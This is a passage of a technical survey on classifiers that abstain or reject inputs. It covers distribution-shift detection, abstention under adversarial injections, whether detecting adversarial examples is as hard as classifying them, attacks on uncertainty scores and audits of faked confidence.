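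To account for overfitting, the Detectron repeats the procedure on 100 ordinary batches of the same size. It raises an alarm if the networks disagree more on the test batch than on 95 of these, which keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%. A variant compares the entropy of the networks' average predictions instead of counting disagreements. The idea is that a shift is harmful only if the training data no longer determine the right answers on the new inputs. If they still do, it should be hard to make the networks disagree.

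The table shows how often the entropy variant detected a real shift, alongside the detection rate of the best of seven other methods in each case. The shifts were a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, tissue slides from different hospitals, and heart disease records from different health systems.

| Data | Test inputs | Detectron | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new version | 10 | 35% | 33% |
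| CIFAR-10, new version | 50 | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 97% | 42% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 100% | 89% |
| Heart disease records | 10 | 45% | 15% |
| Heart disease records | 50 | 100% | 98% |

The Detectron's advantage on the slides and heart records is greatest with very small batches. Like a TDS learner, it tests a whole batch, but disagreements on individual inputs are also informative. On CIFAR-10, the original classifier became more accurate on the remaining images as the method removed those on which the networks disagreed. The test depends on how long the networks train, because with too much training they disagree on nearly everything, including ordinary inputs. It can also fail to detect a harmful shift if the model is too simple to express the alternatives.

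### Going back to a radius

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) keeps the test batch and the option to reject, but returns to attacks within a radius r. Its system rejects an input if the classifier's label changes anywhere within r/3 of it. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image x to z, and let q be the point one third of the way from x to z. If the classifier gives the correct label everywhere within r/3 of q, then any label the system accepts at z is also correct. This is because q and z are at most 2r/3 apart, so the balls of radius r/3 around them touch or overlap. The label is constant within each ball, so both balls have the same label.

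If the system has the test batch, it can look for a classifier whose label is constant around the points where q might lie. Because it has access only to z and not q, it has to require a constant label over a larger area, and it may find no suitable classifier. If some rule in C is correct on all inputs under attacks of size up to 2r/3, the error bound is of order d/n. An earlier method that used the batch without rejection needed a rule that withstands attacks of size up to 2r.

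A practical version for deep networks reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The best earlier result without rejection or access to the batch was 66.6%. The two figures measure different things, because Palumbo and colleagues count rejecting an attacked image as a success and rejecting a clean image as an error.

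## Abstaining on a stream to which an adversary can add inputs

Rejectron needs a clean training set and a whole batch of test inputs. A website that checks uploaded photographs as they arrive has neither, because it must answer or abstain on one photograph at a time, and an attacker may have added any of the earlier photographs it learned from. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of this situation that is the sequential counterpart of PQ learning.

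### The injection model

An adversary first picks a distribution of clean inputs and a true yes-or-no rule from a known class. The stream then runs for T rounds:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input in this round.
2. If so, the adversary picks any input at all. If not, the round is clean and the input is a fresh random draw from the clean distribution.
3. The learner sees the input and answers "yes", answers "no" or abstains.
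4. The learner sees the correct label, but never finds out whether the round was clean.

A wrong answer always counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts only when the adversary did not inject the input. The learner can therefore abstain on injected inputs without penalty, even if they make up half the stream. The adversary can't falsify labels in this model, so an injected stop sign still has the label "stop".

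Seeing every label is realistic in some applications. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. The correct branch soon becomes known, whether the processor predicts or waits. However, a car that abstains on a road sign and leaves it to the driver may never receive the label.

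### Between random and adversarial streams

Suppose again that a system reduces each photograph to one number, and that the photograph shows a stop sign exactly when the number is at least some unknown a. These threshold rules have VC dimension 1. If every input is random, a learner can use any threshold consistent with the labels so far, and its number of mistakes will grow only like log T. The same holds, up to a factor, for every class with finite VC dimension.

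If the adversary chooses every input and the learner has to answer, thresholds become impossible to learn. Each time, the adversary submits the number halfway between the highest known "not stop" and the lowest known "stop", where both labels are still possible. For any learner that doesn't randomise, some value of a makes all T answers wrong. The Littlestone dimension, which determines how many mistakes the adversary can force on such streams, is infinite for thresholds.

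In this case, a learner is never wrong if it abstains in the gap between the closest inputs known to have different labels. Injected inputs can only narrow this gap. The n-th clean input can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the boundary a than all earlier clean inputs on its side. At most two of the first n clean inputs are the closest on their side, and each of the n inputs is equally likely to come last, so the probability of abstaining on the n-th is at most 2/n. Over a million clean rounds, the expected number of abstentions is at most about 28.

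The same caution fails for intervals because a learner that has seen no stop signs would have to abstain on almost everything, as in the batch setting. Goel and colleagues suggest answering whenever the nearest earlier examples on both sides have the same label. With one interval, this causes at most one mistake, because the mistake reveals where the interval is. After that, each end behaves like a threshold. A learner for richer classes also has to risk some mistakes, and needs a way to decide which ones would give it enough information.

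### When the learner knows the clean distribution

Let V be the set of rules that the learner has not yet ruled out. V shatters k inputs if its rules can label them in all 2ᵏ ways. Let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k fresh clean draws, with ρ₀(V) = 1. Blanchard and colleagues combine these probabilities into one measure of the remaining uncertainty:

Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + βᵈρ_d(V),

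where d is the VC dimension and β is a number the user picks. For a new input x, let V₀ be the rules in V that answer "no" and V₁ those that answer "yes". The learner abstains if Θ(V₀) and Θ(V₁) are both above ¾Θ(V). Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger value. After a mistake, it discards every rule that would have made the same mistake.

For thresholds, ρ₁ is the share of clean inputs that fall in the gap. If that share is 10% and β is 1,000,000, Θ is 100,001. Suppose a new input splits the gap into parts with 8% and 2% of the clean inputs. Θ would be 80,001 for the first part and 20,001 for the second. Because 20,001 is well below ¾ of 100,001, the learner gives the answer that would leave the 8% part. If that answer is wrong, the gap shrinks to the 2% part. The learner abstains only when fewer than one in a million clean inputs fall in the gap.

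Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ, and it never drops below 1 because the true rule always stays in V. Each mistake reduces Θ to the smaller of the two values, which is at most ¾ of the old one. The learner therefore makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes.

For abstentions, take any k inputs. If V₀ or V₁ shatters them, so does V. If both do, V also shatters the k inputs together with x. Adding this up over all k gives

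Θ(V₀) + Θ(V₁) ≤ Θ(V) + E(x),

where E(x) is the sum over k of βᵏ times the probability that V shatters x together with k fresh clean draws. When the learner abstains, the left side is above 1.5Θ(V), so E(x) is above Θ(V)/2. But if x is itself a clean draw, the average of E(x) is ρ₁ + βρ₂ + … + βᵈ⁻¹ρ_d, which is at most Θ(V)/β. By Markov's inequality, E(x) exceeds Θ(V)/2 with probability at most 2/β. The expected number of clean abstentions over T rounds is then at most 2T/β.

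Setting β = T gives at most d ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes and at most two clean abstentions in expectation. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the mistake bound is about 480, however many inputs the adversary injects. Setting β = 100T raises it to about 640 and lowers the bound on expected clean abstentions to 0.02. The adversary may choose each injection after seeing everything so far. The learner needs no labels after abstentions because it learns only from mistakes.

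The 2023 method tracked one ρ_k at a time, starting from k = d. It allowed about d² log T mistakes and 6d clean abstentions, or roughly 1,400 and 60 in this example. Its inventors conjectured that the number of mistakes should grow in proportion to d, and the combined measure confirms this.

Knowing the clean distribution is a strong assumption, since the learner has to compute some extremely small probabilities. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that the number of samples needed to estimate the 2023 method's probabilities directly would grow like T to a power of order d.

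### The price of not knowing it

Edelman and Goel proved in February 2026 that a learner without this knowledge can't avoid on the order of √T errors, counting both mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs, even for some classes of VC dimension 1. In their example, the inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each rule answers "yes" along one path from the root to a leaf and "no" everywhere else.

Suppose every node has 1,000 children and the stream consists of 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. Each block shows random children of the next node on the hidden path, and only one of those children is a "yes". One block, picked at random, is clean. The adversary injects the other 999 blocks, which look the same as the clean one.

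When a new child appears and the block's "yes" has not yet turned up, the learner can answer "no", with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, or abstain, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the round is clean and the abstention counts as an error. Over the million rounds, these small chances add up to at least about 430 expected errors. A learner that knew the clean distribution would make at most 48 mistakes and two expected abstentions on clean rounds.

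The table shows how quickly upper bounds approached this limit. The last column ignores constants, logarithms and the VC dimension.

| Result | Rules covered | Total errors grow like | At a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, 2023 | VC dimension 1 | √T | 1,000 |
| Edelman and Goel, February 2026 | Half-planes | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Yu and Blanchard, February 2026 | Any finite VC dimension | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |
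| Blanchard and colleagues, November 2026 | Any finite VC dimension | √T | 1,000 |

An attacker who adds correctly labelled training examples can make half-planes (rules that answer "yes" on one side of a line) fail on a chosen test input. The result for half-planes was therefore surprising, because that attack achieves little here. The attacker must inject many inputs to spoil one clean round.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives a method that works for every class of finite VC dimension. A moderate number of clean inputs is enough to estimate the shattering probabilities, but the learner isn't told which inputs are clean. It runs a separate copy of the method for every possible guess and combines their answers. One of the guesses is correct, but combining so many copies weakens the guarantee. The method makes on the order of T^(3a) mistakes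 and abstains on the order of d²T^(1−a) times on clean inputs, where the user picks a between 0 and 1/3.

The November method does not use guesses. It can't treat past inputs as a sample from the clean distribution, because an attacker could inject thousands of copies of one photograph. Each copy determines the label of the others, so the share of past inputs with an undetermined label would fall towards zero even though the learner had learned nothing.

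Blanchard and colleagues replace the share with a sum. Each set of k past examples adds βᵏ to the sum if the labels of all the other examples leave every labelling of the set possible. The learner applies the same ¾ rule as before, with a small β. Each new example multiplies the sum by at most 1 + β, each mistake multiplies it by at most ¾, and the sum never falls below 1, so the number of mistakes is at most of order βT.

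The limit on abstentions comes from exchangeability, as in conformal prediction. In any history, at most about 2d/β examples would have made the learner abstain if they had come last. All orders of the clean examples are equally likely, so the i-th clean input is one of these examples with probability at most about 2d/(βi).

For d = 10, T = 1,000,000 rounds and β = √(d/T), these bounds allow about 11,000 mistakes and 39,000 clean abstentions, compared with 480 mistakes and two clean abstentions when the distribution is known. Giving older examples more weight removes a factor of log T from the bound on abstentions. The bounds are then on the order of Tᵃ mistakes and dT^(1−a) clean abstentions for any chosen 0 ≤ a < 1, so lowering one raises the other.

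No learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. If a learner makes at most A clean abstentions in expectation, with A between d and T/32, some stream forces at least dT/(1024A) expected mistakes. The constant is far from tight. In the example with d = 10, the lower bound for a learner allowed 3,162 clean abstentions is only about three expected mistakes.

### Adversaries that adapt and labels that stay hidden

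The exchangeability argument reorders the clean inputs and keeps the injected ones fixed. It therefore works only if the adversary chose all the injections in advance. If later injections depended on earlier clean inputs, reordering the clean inputs would change the injections.

For adversaries that adapt, Blanchard and colleagues return to combining many guesses, and prove nearly the same dependence on T for classes with a finite "reduction dimension". In such a class, the number of different sets of rules that can remain after a few labelled examples, when the rules are compared on n test points, grows only polynomially with n. Linear classifiers have this property. But the bounds include a factor of log⁴T, which is about 36,000 at a million rounds, so they are too large to be useful for a stream of that length. Whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against such adversaries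 is still open.

Hiding labels when the learner abstains matters less, although the learner's decisions then determine which labelled examples it keeps, so these are no longer exchangeable. The learner can solve this by keeping every input without its label, using labels only after mistakes, and resetting the set of possible rules from time to time. If the adversary fixes its injections in advance, this adds only on the order of d log³T abstentions on clean inputs. All these methods remain theoretical, because computing the measure of uncertainty typically takes time exponential in d.

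### When labels can be wrong

A single false label would make the methods above discard the true rule. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) extends the model to noisy labels for thresholds. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows the adversary to choose every label and compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best rule in the class.

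His method uses brackets, which are pairs of rules where the second answers "yes" whenever the first does. For thresholds, the pair might be "stop from 0.52 upwards" and "stop from 0.50 upwards". An expert based on this bracket answers when the two rules agree and abstains on inputs between 0.50 and 0.52. If the best threshold is 0.51, that threshold also makes every mistake the expert makes. The learner picks an expert at random for each input, and lowers an expert's chance of being picked whenever its answer is wrong.

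The learner builds brackets without knowing the clean distribution by dividing the stream into blocks. Before each new block, it chooses brackets whose two rules agree on every past input, and therefore on every past clean input. Once there have been enough clean inputs, the two rules will rarely disagree on a new one. The learner doesn't need to identify the clean inputs, and the argument also holds if the adversary adapts.

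With the best choice of block length, the number of abstentions on clean inputs and the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule both grow like T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the class. With correct labels, both grow like √T. The method covers linear classifiers and neural networks whose units output 0 or 1, but some classes of VC dimension 2 need far too many brackets. The comparison with the best rule is also less reassuring if the adversary injects many false labels, because even the best rule may then make many mistakes.

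### Policies that stop when their environment changes

A self-driving car's actions also affect which inputs it receives next. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a learner that imitates an expert driver. It has recordings of what the driver saw and did in one city, but only of what the driver saw in a second city, such as dashcam footage. The learned policy should rarely stop in the first city and, in the second, should do about as well as the expert until it stops.

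The SeqRejectron algorithm extends Rejectron to sequences of actions. It finds the policies that reproduce all the recorded actions, chooses one to drive and uses a few others as validators. The car stops as soon as any validator would act differently from the driving policy.

A few validators are enough for a drive of any length. If K + 1 policies are drawn independently from the same distribution, then on any one drive at most one of them can disagree with the driving policy before all the others do, and each is equally likely to be that one. So if K of them serve as validators, the probability that they all disagree later than the remaining policy is at most 1/(K + 1). A minimax argument then shows that some way of choosing validators works whichever of the possible policies the expert follows. Applying Rejectron separately at every step would give a bound that requires more data, by a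 factor of the number of steps squared.

Goel, Pei and Wang tested an approximate version on simulated control tasks and Atari games, with 30 labelled demonstrations each. An expert took over whenever the policy stopped. The table shows how far this handover closed the gap between the unaided policy and the expert.

| Task | Change in the new environment | Gap closed | Training-environment episodes stopped |
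|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motors at 40% of their torque | 51% | 1.6% |

On the pendulum, carefully chosen validators did much better than randomly chosen ones, but on the other tasks the difference was within the noise. The method closed none of the gap when the walker was shoved only once, at the start, because the states that followed looked like those in training. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over late was worse than never handing over.

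The theory limits how often the policy stops in the new environment only if the expert's recordings there resemble those from training. It also requires recordings of the expert in that environment before the policy runs there, and the tests assume that the expert can take over at any moment without penalty.

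## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

Many defences against adversarial perturbations assume that detecting an altered input, such as a modified stop sign, is easier than classifying it correctly. A detector only has to answer a yes-or-no question, and the driver can deal with any sign it rejects. Sceptics think the two tasks are about equally hard. They point out that most published detectors failed against attackers who knew about them, and they cite a theorem showing that any good detector can be turned into a good classifier.

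### The record of published detectors

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against three attackers. The first doesn't know there is a detector, the second knows how the detector works but not its parameters, and the third knows both. Six of the ten did significantly worse than expected even against the first attacker. Against the third, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

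One of the ten detectors was a network trained on examples of attacks. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of new attacks by someone unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes to the images only 10% larger on average. On CIFAR-10, the detector had to reject 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of attacks, even when the attacker was unaware of it.

The detectors had learned to recognise particular attacks rather than a property shared by all attacked images. Success against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who adapts, and success on handwritten digits may not carry over to photographs.

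Later re-evaluations covered defences of all kinds. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers broke seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and that another team broke all thirteen it examined in 2020. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) found that the test set for AmI, a detector from 2018, contained only attacked images. A rule that rejects everything would therefore have scored perfectly.

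Newer papers such as *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) and *GraphRectify* (2026) include attacks aimed at the detector itself. Such tests can give disappointing results. In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far left a classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, on attacks against both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label.

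On CIFAR-10, this rejected about 5.5% of clean images. When attackers could change each pixel by up to 8/255, 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. The figure was 96% for attacks limited by ℓ2 distance instead, which the verifier had not been trained on.

An adversarially trained classifier can do about as well without a detector. In *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues list one with the same basic design that classifies 52% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attacks of up to 8/255. But it classifies 86% of clean images correctly, compared with 93% for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's classifier.

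### Turning a detector into a classifier

A detector is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it accepts x with the correct label and, for every image within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly. A classifier is robust on x at distance ε if it correctly labels every image within ε of x. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust at distance ε on, say, 75% of images yields a classifier robust at distance ε/2 on at least 75%.

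The classifier handles a received image x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search for any image within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.

Suppose the detector is robust on a stop sign x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search will still find an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different accepted image x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x and its label is correct too.

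Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111. If one or two digits flip, the receiver gets a string that is neither of these, and so detects the error. If only one digit flips, the receiver can also correct it by choosing the nearer of the two valid strings. A code that can detect up to d errors can correct up to half as many, rounded down.

Tramèr also proved the converse, using a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This resembles the certify-or-reject rule, but it protects against attacks of size ε, twice the radius it checks. If an attacker moves x by ε to x̂, the midpoint is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is close to x. If the system accepts x̂, then x̂ has the same label as the midpoint, so its label is correct too. The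 proof needs a midpoint, which always exists for pixel distances but not for some other measures. For example, no text lies halfway between two texts that differ by one word.

Apart from computing time, then, the option to reject attacked images is worth a factor of two in the radius.

### What published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. When a paper didn't report how often its detector was robust, he calculated a lower bound by subtracting the classifier's error rate, the false alarm rate and the miss rate from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, tested against attacks up to an ℓ2 distance of 4, these rates were 5%, 20% and 19% respectively, which gives a lower bound of 56%. By the theorem, this detector implied a classifier that is robust on at least 56% of images at a distance of 2, while the best classifier at the time was robust on 10%.

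The table compares six of the detectors with the best classifiers of the time at half the distance.

| Images | Limit on the attack | Detector robust on at least | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 distance 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 distance 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel | 76% | 30% |
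| ImageNet | 2/255 per pixel | 30% | 55% |

For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was better than any that existed, though none of the papers claimed this. Most had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors. In one test on handwritten digits, the attacker could make changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, enough to turn a 3 into an 8.

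Certified defences come with proofs, so later attacks can't overturn their results. These results closely fit the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector was robust on 37% of images at a distance of 8/255, and a certified classifier on 39% at 4/255. At double those distances, the figures were 32% and 33%. Tramèr gives this agreement less weight because extra computation clearly helps with certification. Given unlimited time, one could check every image within the radius.

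### Where the theorem does not apply

The search in step 2 is far too slow for a neural network, so the theorem does not rule out a fast detector where no fast robust classifier exists. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust, and that the main obstacle seems to be a lack of data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can produce networks that classify every training image correctly under attack but still fail on many new images. His construction needs no extra training data, so he thinks a breakthrough in detection would be as surprising as one in classification. His argument rests on experience, but researchers have constructed artificial problems in which robust classification does require more computation.

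In a related problem, detection can be faster than learning. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers an attacker who tampers with a model so that it gives the wrong answer on a secret input. To go unnoticed, the tampering must affect very few inputs. In a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, few inputs reach the deepest endpoints. A defender can therefore reject inputs that go too deep, which takes much less time than learning the tree. The attacker changes the model instead of the input, so the result doesn't contradict Tramèr's.

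The attacker's computing power matters too. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that if attackers have quadratically more computing power than the defender, every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools all defenders in a given class.

The theorem also counts rejecting a clean image as a failure, just like a wrong answer. Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector rejects 20% of clean images, and attacks of up to 8/255 can get a wrong label accepted for only another 1%. The implied classifier is robust on at least 79% of images at 4/255, which the best classifiers already achieved in 2022. But that classifier could be wrong on the other 21%, whereas the detector gives wrong answers on only 1%. The difference matters for a car that can hand over to its driver, and the theorem doesn't rule out such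 a detector.

Finally, the detector and the classifier must face the same kind of perturbation, and its size must be a true distance, so that two changes of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Patches, such as stickers on a sign, don't meet this condition, because two small patches in opposite corners don't make one patch of twice the size. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested patch defences against attackers who knew how they worked. The attackers easily bypassed SAC, but PAD held up well.

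The theorem also doesn't cover systems that look at more than one image. An attacker who can't inspect the model may have to submit thousands of similar images to find one that works, and a system that remembers earlier images can look for this pattern. In one test in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026), two standard attacks of this kind never succeeded against the paper's new system, but succeeded 35% and 55% of the time against an earlier one, Blacklight. This protection doesn't work against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can search for an attack privately.

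### Putting a price on rejection

Supporters of a reject option can accept the theorem and use the option for a different purpose. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) notes that adversarially trained networks classify more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. A system should therefore reject the images it would mislabel, whether or not someone has altered them. *ATRO* (2020) builds Chow's fixed cost of rejection into adversarial training so the network can abstain on the most severe attacks.

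Most earlier tests counted every rejection of an altered image as a success. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) show that this can be misleading. On handwritten digits, a method called CCAT rejected under 2% of clean images and was robust on 75.5% when attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for 99.3% of the images, it also rejected at least one version in which no pixel changed by more than 0.02. An attacker could therefore get almost any image rejected with changes too small to justify rejecting it.

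Chen and colleagues instead charge less for rejecting images with larger changes. In the simplest version, rejecting an image that has moved by at most αε is an error, and rejecting one that has moved further is free. Accepting a wrong label is always an error. Their selective classifier takes an ordinary classifier f and rejects any image within δε of a decision boundary. It makes an error on x only if f mislabels some image within a certain distance of x. There are two cases:

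- If the system accepts a wrong label on an image up to ε away, there is no boundary within δε of that image. Moving δε back towards x therefore leaves the label unchanged, so f makes a mistake within (1 − δ)ε of x.
- If the system rejects an image up to αε away, f gives two different labels within δε of that image. At least one of them is wrong, so f makes a mistake within (α + δ)ε of x.

The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which makes both distances (1 + α)ε/2. If rejecting an altered image never counts as an error, α is 0 and f only has to be robust at ε/2, as in Tramèr's converse. If rejecting images altered by up to ε/2 counts as an error, α is ½ and f must be robust at ¾ε. If every rejection counts as an error, α is 1 and f must be robust at the full ε, so the option to reject gives no advantage. Chen and colleagues prove that no selective classifier can improve on these results in the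 worst case.

Their practical method, CPR, uses a standard attack to search for nearby label changes. They measured the share of CIFAR-10 images on which attacks caused an error, counting a rejection as an error if the perturbation was within a tenth of the radius. At 8/255, this share was 42.9% for CPR and 50.0% for the best earlier method, with thresholds that rejected about 5% of correctly classified clean images. At 16/255, twice the size used in training, the shares were 78.1% and 84.9%. The improvement is modest but believable, since CPR implies a classifier that is robust on only 57% of images at 4/255 and so easily passes Tramèr's check.

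### Attacks on the uncertainty score

A reject option gives attackers a second target. They can raise the uncertainty of ordinary inputs to overload the people who review rejections, for example by making a hospital order needless tests. They can also lower the uncertainty of inputs that a person ought to check.

Ledda and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can produce by changing an image within a given radius. They tested two networks that assign every pixel to one of 21 classes, so the entropy can be at most 3.04. With changes of up to 8/255, the average gap was 2.64 for an ordinary network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one.

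Their explanation is that adversarial training makes networks less confident. Suppose there are two classes, the more likely one has true probability z, and an attack can shift the network's output by β. The output that minimises the training loss is then z − β(2z − 1), which is 0.74 for z = 0.9 and β = 0.2. An attacker who wants the network to look certain must therefore shift its output further. Raising its uncertainty is also harder, because uncertainty is highest at the decision boundary and adversarial training makes the boundary harder to reach.

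This protection is incomplete. One adversarially trained network distinguished CIFAR-10 images from ten unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of 0.840. Attacks of up to 8/255 that lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images reduced the AUROC to 0.348, which is worse than chance. Another network's AUROC fell only from 0.836 to 0.674.

Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of their weights, are vulnerable too. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked one trained on handwritten digits. Its predictions normally had higher entropy on letters than on digits, but changing the images by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 nearly removed the difference. It was easier to raise the entropy on digits than to lower it on letters.

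Even attacks that aim only to change the predicted label can lower uncertainty. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), changes of just 1/255 reduced both CLIP's accuracy and its uncertainty on most of the 16 data sets.

### Providers that fake uncertainty

The company running a model can also abuse rejection. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender who wants to turn away a certain group without openly refusing them. The lender trains the model to give low-confidence predictions for these applicants, then sends them through a long review that many will abandon.

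To show that this is feasible, they trained a network to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 groups and artificially lowered its confidence on willow trees. The target probabilities for willows were about 0.19 for the correct group and 0.04 for each of the others. The network still classified 92% of willows correctly, so checking its accuracy would not reveal a problem. But its confidence was much too low for its accuracy, and its overall calibration error rose from 0.066 to 0.182.

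Their proposed audit checks for this mismatch. The auditor supplies reference data, and the provider runs the model on it. The provider then proves cryptographically that the confidence scores came from its model and that the calibration error in every confidence bin is below an agreed limit. The proof is zero-knowledge, which means it reveals nothing except that these claims are true.

For a small loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per reference example. For a large image network, the estimate was 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per image, so a thousand images would take almost four days. The audit works only if the reference data include enough people from the affected group. A model can also be badly calibrated without any intent to deceive, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish fraud.

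### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A fast version of Tramèr's construction would turn any robust detector into a usable robust classifier, which would largely vindicate the sceptics who doubt that detection is easier. Tramèr considers a fast version implausible with his current method, which searches for a nearby image that the detector accepts.

To prove them wrong, someone would need a detector that clearly beats the factor of two and withstands attackers who know how it works. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier that Ledda and colleagues list correctly classifies 71% of images at 8/255. A detector would therefore have to be robust on well over 71% at 16/255, with rejected clean images counted as failures. CPR was robust on about 22% at that distance. A certified detector that did much better than certified classifiers do at half the distance would be stronger evidence, since no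 later attack could break it.

Whether a car should have a reject option is a separate question, which depends on the drawbacks of handing over control. To answer it, researchers could train a selective classifier and an ordinary robust classifier on the same data and attack both as strongly as possible. They could then compare the wrong answers the reject option prevents with the handovers it causes, including those an attacker can force with tiny changes to the input.

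## Can unfamiliar inputs be recognised without examples of them?

Detectors that have seen only ordinary photographs often do well on benchmarks, as the DINOv3 results showed. Researchers have also proved that no detector can recognise every possible kind of unfamiliar input. These findings are compatible because a benchmark contains only a few kinds of unfamiliar image. The dispute is over which is the better guide to what a car will meet on the road.

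### Learning to detect what the training data lack

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define when OOD detection is learnable. A learner receives n labelled ordinary photographs. It is then tested on a mixture in which a share α is OOD, and it should reject the OOD photographs and label the rest correctly. OOD detection is learnable for a collection of distribution pairs (one ordinary, one OOD) if a single learning method works for every pair, meaning that its expected error exceeds that of the best available rule by at most ε(n), which must shrink to zero as n grows. The method must also work for every α, because the ordinary photographs don't show how common OOD ones will be.

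Learning is impossible under this definition if the two distributions overlap, so that the same photograph could come from either. A British "50" sign, for example, looks like a French one but means miles per hour. Suppose a system reduces each photograph to one number, with ordinary photographs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and OOD ones from 0.5 to 1.5. If α is 10%, the best rule accepts everything up to 1 and is wrong on 5% of test photographs. If α is 90%, the best rule rejects everything above 0.5 and is also wrong on 5%. Either rule is wrong on 45% if used with the other value of α, and tossing a coin for each photograph between 0.5 and 1 gives 25% errors in both cases. The training photographs don't depend on α, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

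Fang and colleagues also proved that learning can fail when the distributions don't overlap. Fully connected neural networks can then learn only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10. If any image outside the training set might be OOD, the only safe rule is to accept only exact copies of training images, which would mean rejecting practically every new photograph.

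### How much separation is enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) ask in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* which further assumptions make learning possible. They distinguish uniform learning, where one training set size, fixed in advance, is enough for every distribution pair in the collection, from non-uniform learning. In non-uniform learning, the learner decides when it has seen enough photographs, and that number may depend on the distribution.

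The table gives their results. In the last four rows, the learner is given the minimum distance, the degree of smoothness or the fact that the region is convex, meaning it has no holes or dents.

| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A minimum distance between ordinary and OOD inputs | Possible | Possible if ordinary inputs lie in a region of known size |
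| No overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Possible | Possible if ordinary inputs lie in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and ordinary inputs fill a convex region | Impossible with two or more features | Impossible with two or more features |
| The same, and ordinary inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible with two or more features |

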